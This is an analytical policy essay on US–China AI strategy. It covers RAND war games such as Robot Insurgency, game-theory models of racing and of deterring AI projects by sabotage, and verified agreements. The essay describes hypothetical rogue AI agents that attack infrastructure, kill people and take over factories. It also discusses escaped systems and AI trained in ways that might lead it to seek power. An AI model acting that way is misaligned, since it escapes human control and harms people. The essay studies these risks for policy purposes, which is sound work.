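RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and have begun taking over factories.

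At first, nobody knows who is behind the attack. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

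A promise of immediate military retaliation for any deadly cyberattack would therefore have failed this test, because it would have pushed the United States into a confrontation with China just before it needed China's help. Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A sound posture could start with these and delay retaliation until investigators have identified the attacker.

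Waiting would be hard, though. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks made players favour more aggressive responses. Players also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the emergency. They did not know which systems the government could shut down, what the shutdowns would do to the economy, or what the AI agents were trying to do. In the second half, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

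All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could meet part of that need. But players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The two governments should therefore make sure their channel does not depend on ordinary networks.

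In Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, China has a lead in AI-run hacking. This raises the question of whether a government should respond to a rival's capability alone or wait until the rival attacks.

In July 2026 American lawmakers took part in a war game that began at a later stage, with AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. Defense One (2026) reports that officials have long feared attacks on the ports, railways and airports that the United States uses to move troops and equipment overseas. Representative Michael McCaul estimated that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI, which he did not consider very long. In a crisis over Taiwan, even repairable damage to a port could be serious, because a delay of a few days might decide whether American forces arrived in time.

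### How beliefs about AGI affect preventive attack

The disagreement among the Two Moonshots players matters because the same beliefs can lead to war. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever gets there first. According to Import AI, this creates a dilemma, because teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack, but withholding that information is hard to defend.

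RAND's April 2026 Breakwater simulation concerns how beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the decision whether to attack preventively. A separate, simplified calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm of a preventive war at 40 and the harm of American domination at 100. They expect domination if the United States reaches AGI, but each year there is a 15 percent chance that the danger will pass, perhaps because China catches up or the two governments reach an agreement.

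- If they expect AGI in one year, doing nothing leaves an 85 percent chance of domination, an expected harm of 85. Attacking at once costs 40, so they attack.
- If they expect AGI in five years, they can wait for four and attack only if the danger remains. The chance that it does is 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.52 × 40 ≈ 21. They wait.

The leaders in both cases fear domination equally, but only those who expect AGI soon start a war. An American company that exaggerates how close it is to AGI could therefore make a Chinese attack more likely.

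Waiting also becomes less attractive if an attack will be harder later, so building protection can encourage an attack before the work is finished, even if the finished protection would discourage one. If American companies spent the four years burying and dispersing their data centres, so that a later war would do 80 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting would be about 42 units. Attacking at once would then be slightly better.

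### Sabotage in tabletop games

The RAND exercises stop after the players recommend a response, so they do not show whether sabotage would work. Other games have let players try it. MIRI's David Abecassis reports that in two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he called this a limited sample.

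In these games, players accepted ongoing sabotage as part of developing AI and carried on. That counts against the hope that mutual vulnerability would lead states to stop. The result is somewhat more encouraging about escalation, because Abecassis describes the pattern as stable.

However, the result is weak evidence about real sabotage. A game's designer decides how much damage each attack does, and a designer who believes that developers recover quickly will produce games in which they do. The number of games also matters. If sabotage halted a project in one out of five games on average, there would still be a 26 percent chance that it never did so in six games.

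### Why exercises cannot predict a rival's choice

Every player in the Robot Insurgency runs was on the American side. China appeared only in the briefings, with no player to misread a message or call a bluff on its behalf. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in American plans, but it cannot show whether a threat would deter Beijing.

Some players from other countries have taken part in similar exercises. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, some of them for international partners. CIGI, a Canadian research institute, based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Canadians may notice things that Americans miss, but they can't replace people who know how the Chinese leadership makes decisions. Even Chinese scholars might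 avoid saying what they thought their government would really do.

Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will end in two hours. Some may recommend an attack they would never order in reality, while others may be more cautious than a frightened president with exhausted advisers would be.

Small numbers of games make comparisons unreliable. Suppose organisers run a game 12 times, six with a declared threshold and six without, and the Chinese team stops its project in four of the games with the threshold and two of those without. If the declaration made no difference and six of the 12 teams were going to stop anyway, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the declaration's favour about 28 percent of the time. RAND has gone further with Viral Uplift, a scenario about an AI-designed virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential*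 report, describe ten exercises with 119 participants. Ten exercises is still few for comparing several versions of a threat.

Smith and colleagues use RAND's results to find issues that deserve more study, not as forecasts. They say that judging which policies are best will take more runs. They plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly or a ready-made plan to criticise. That would come closer to testing a posture, although it would still need a team that could respond as China would.

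### Deterrence and three alternatives

A posture that does well in exercises may still be worse than another strategy. The table compares deterrence by sabotage with its main alternatives on three dangers. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments below, not measurements.

| Strategy | War | Loss of control over AI | Domination by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening sabotage | Higher if a threat fails or a false alarm sets off an attack | Lower while the threat slows development | Lower, if sabotage delays the leader for long enough |
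| Racing ahead | Higher, since rivals may attack before they lose | Higher, because speed leaves less time for safety | Lower for the winner, higher for everyone else |
| Withstanding a rival's lead | Lower, if the rival does not attack before defences are ready | Little changed, though an accident may do less damage | Lower, unless the rival's AI can overwhelm any defence |
| Verified agreement to limit development | Lower while both sides comply | Lowest | Lower, if inspectors catch cheating in time |

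### Racing ahead

Racing is the closest of the four to declared American policy. NIPP traces the change to February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect. Washington has since agreed to talks with Beijing, but Trump still wants to preserve the American lead.

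The case for racing depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it will give its owner a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is already racing or soon will be. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that expects to win. They model the choice as a game between two countries and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table gives one country's payoffs.

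| Outcome | The case for racing | Counting the dangers of a race | Doubting that a lead is decisive | Allowing for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, yet if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. A study that RAND summarised in December 2025 found that the race to AGI could take this form. In the last column, racing is the better choice only if the rival is likely to race. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 5*q* and racing has one of 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one third.

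Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution readers to rely on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the numbers determine how much trust a country needs. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 5, *q* would have to exceed one half, and if restraint depended on constant threats of sabotage and was worth only 3.5, two thirds. Their case against racing is therefore strongest when both sides hold back out of cooperation rather than fear.

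They also argue that a country can make its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. American policy since then has made that view harder to defend, though it does not prove that Beijing has chosen to race.

### Whether deterrence is safer than a race

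*Against racing to AGI* treats escalation as a serious drawback of both racing and deterrence and does not say which is worse. A race could weaken nuclear deterrence and leave leaders less time to decide or negotiate. Deterring a forbidden project works only if the leaders on both sides already believe that the project will provoke an attack. If one side does not take the threat seriously, the other has to attack or back down.

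Even in a race, a country that falls behind has reason to sabotage the leader, and may do so without warning because nobody has said which acts would provoke it. A declared threshold, with a believable assurance that states staying below it won't be attacked, could prevent some of those attacks. It could also cause others if it committed a president to act on poor evidence. Deterrence is therefore probably safer than an unrestrained race, but only if states can recognise when a threshold has been crossed and trust each other's assurances.

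*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game model from RAND in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although both sides would do better by cooperating. This suggests that states could drift into sabotage even if nobody wanted that outcome. Preemptive strikes make the contest in the model less stable. Adding the growing dangers of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to the model could make cooperation possible, because both countries would then have more to lose by continuing to compete.

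The effect of deterrence on control over AI is also mixed. Slower development gives researchers more time to make systems safe. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments that threaten each other would want AI that could defeat a powerful enemy, and training for that purpose might encourage systems to seek power. They also expect any delay to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the large data centres that a rival can attack.

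### When mutual threats of sabotage would be stable

Barnett and Scher (2025) compare and rate four possible futures for AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work for MIRI, so their ratings are those of committed participants in the debate.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
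| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Harmful lock-in means bad values or conditions become permanent, as under a global dictatorship that never ends. By these ratings, mutual threats are better than a national project at preventing loss of control, but no better at preventing war.

Barnett and Scher think the threats would be stable only if states could see much of each other's AI projects and sabotage them effectively. In May 2025 they judged that both conditions probably held, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests states' ability to see each other's projects is already weakening.

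Security would also have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing companies' models but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand the best-resourced state hackers. AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025. Reaching level 5 would end the threat of hacking by rival governments, while staying at level 2 or 3 might let others steal the models.

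AI makes this range harder to maintain. As hacking tools improve, criminals will be able to exploit weaknesses that once only a state could use. Companies will have to fix those weaknesses, and rival governments will then be unable to use them either. This is a strong reason to doubt that mutual threats of sabotage could remain stable for long.

### Withstanding a rival's lead

Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The aim is to be able to avoid disaster whichever country leads the race to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from the developments that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

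Under rideout, American leaders can prepare for several possible futures without knowing which will happen. They do not have to recognise an intelligence recursion or decide whether to bomb a data centre. A false alarm about a Chinese breakthrough would be less dangerous, because the United States could wait and see what China did.

Mazarr's related approach, Resilient Equilibrium, adds mutual restraint, better intelligence and enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr expects the danger to be a series of separate harms, such as AI-designed pathogens, cyberattacks and escaped systems, most of which will not come from a great power. Threatening Chinese laboratories would do little about these harms, whereas backup power, better cybersecurity and disaster planning would help whatever the cause.

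The weakness of both strategies is that they let frontier development continue. Backup systems can limit the damage from an escaped AI, but they do not make an escape less likely. Rideout also depends on defences that work against the rival's AI, which nobody can guarantee if that AI is a superintelligence.

A government cannot fully pursue both Rideout, which protects AI projects from attack, and MAIM, which depends on those projects staying vulnerable. A hardening programme would be less provocative if Washington renounced preventive attacks and let China build similar defences.

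### A verified agreement

An agreement to limit development deals most directly with loss of control, because it can stop both countries from building systems they cannot manage. Barnett and Scher propose starting with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work if governments decide to. A country could build its part before agreeing to any halt. This would also help deterrence, because a government that cannot stop its own companies cannot comply with a threat even if it wants to.

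An agreement would need verification and penalties strong enough to make cheating unattractive. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing one and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Unlike threats of sabotage, agreed inspections are unlikely to increase the risk of war. But the paper accepts that more efficient algorithms would make an agreement harder to monitor too.

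Getting governments to sign might be harder still. *AI 2040*, a scenario written to show how an international agreement could work, gives its plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, depending on the author. It also estimates a 48 percent chance that the plan, once adopted, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not give each country a reason to keep its side of a bargain.

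This is a serious objection to relying on an agreement, but the low odds partly reflect what governments want today. A frightening accident could change that quickly, and negotiators would then need inspection methods that they had already tested. The odds are also for one detailed plan, and a narrower agreement, such as one to declare large training runs in advance, would require less of both governments.

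Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation could support each other, with threats giving negotiators more time. They also warn that too much hostility could make cooperation impossible. One way to reduce that danger is to threaten a response to breaches of commitments both sides have already made, such as admitting inspectors or reporting an escaped system. A government that carried out the threat would then be enforcing a shared rule.
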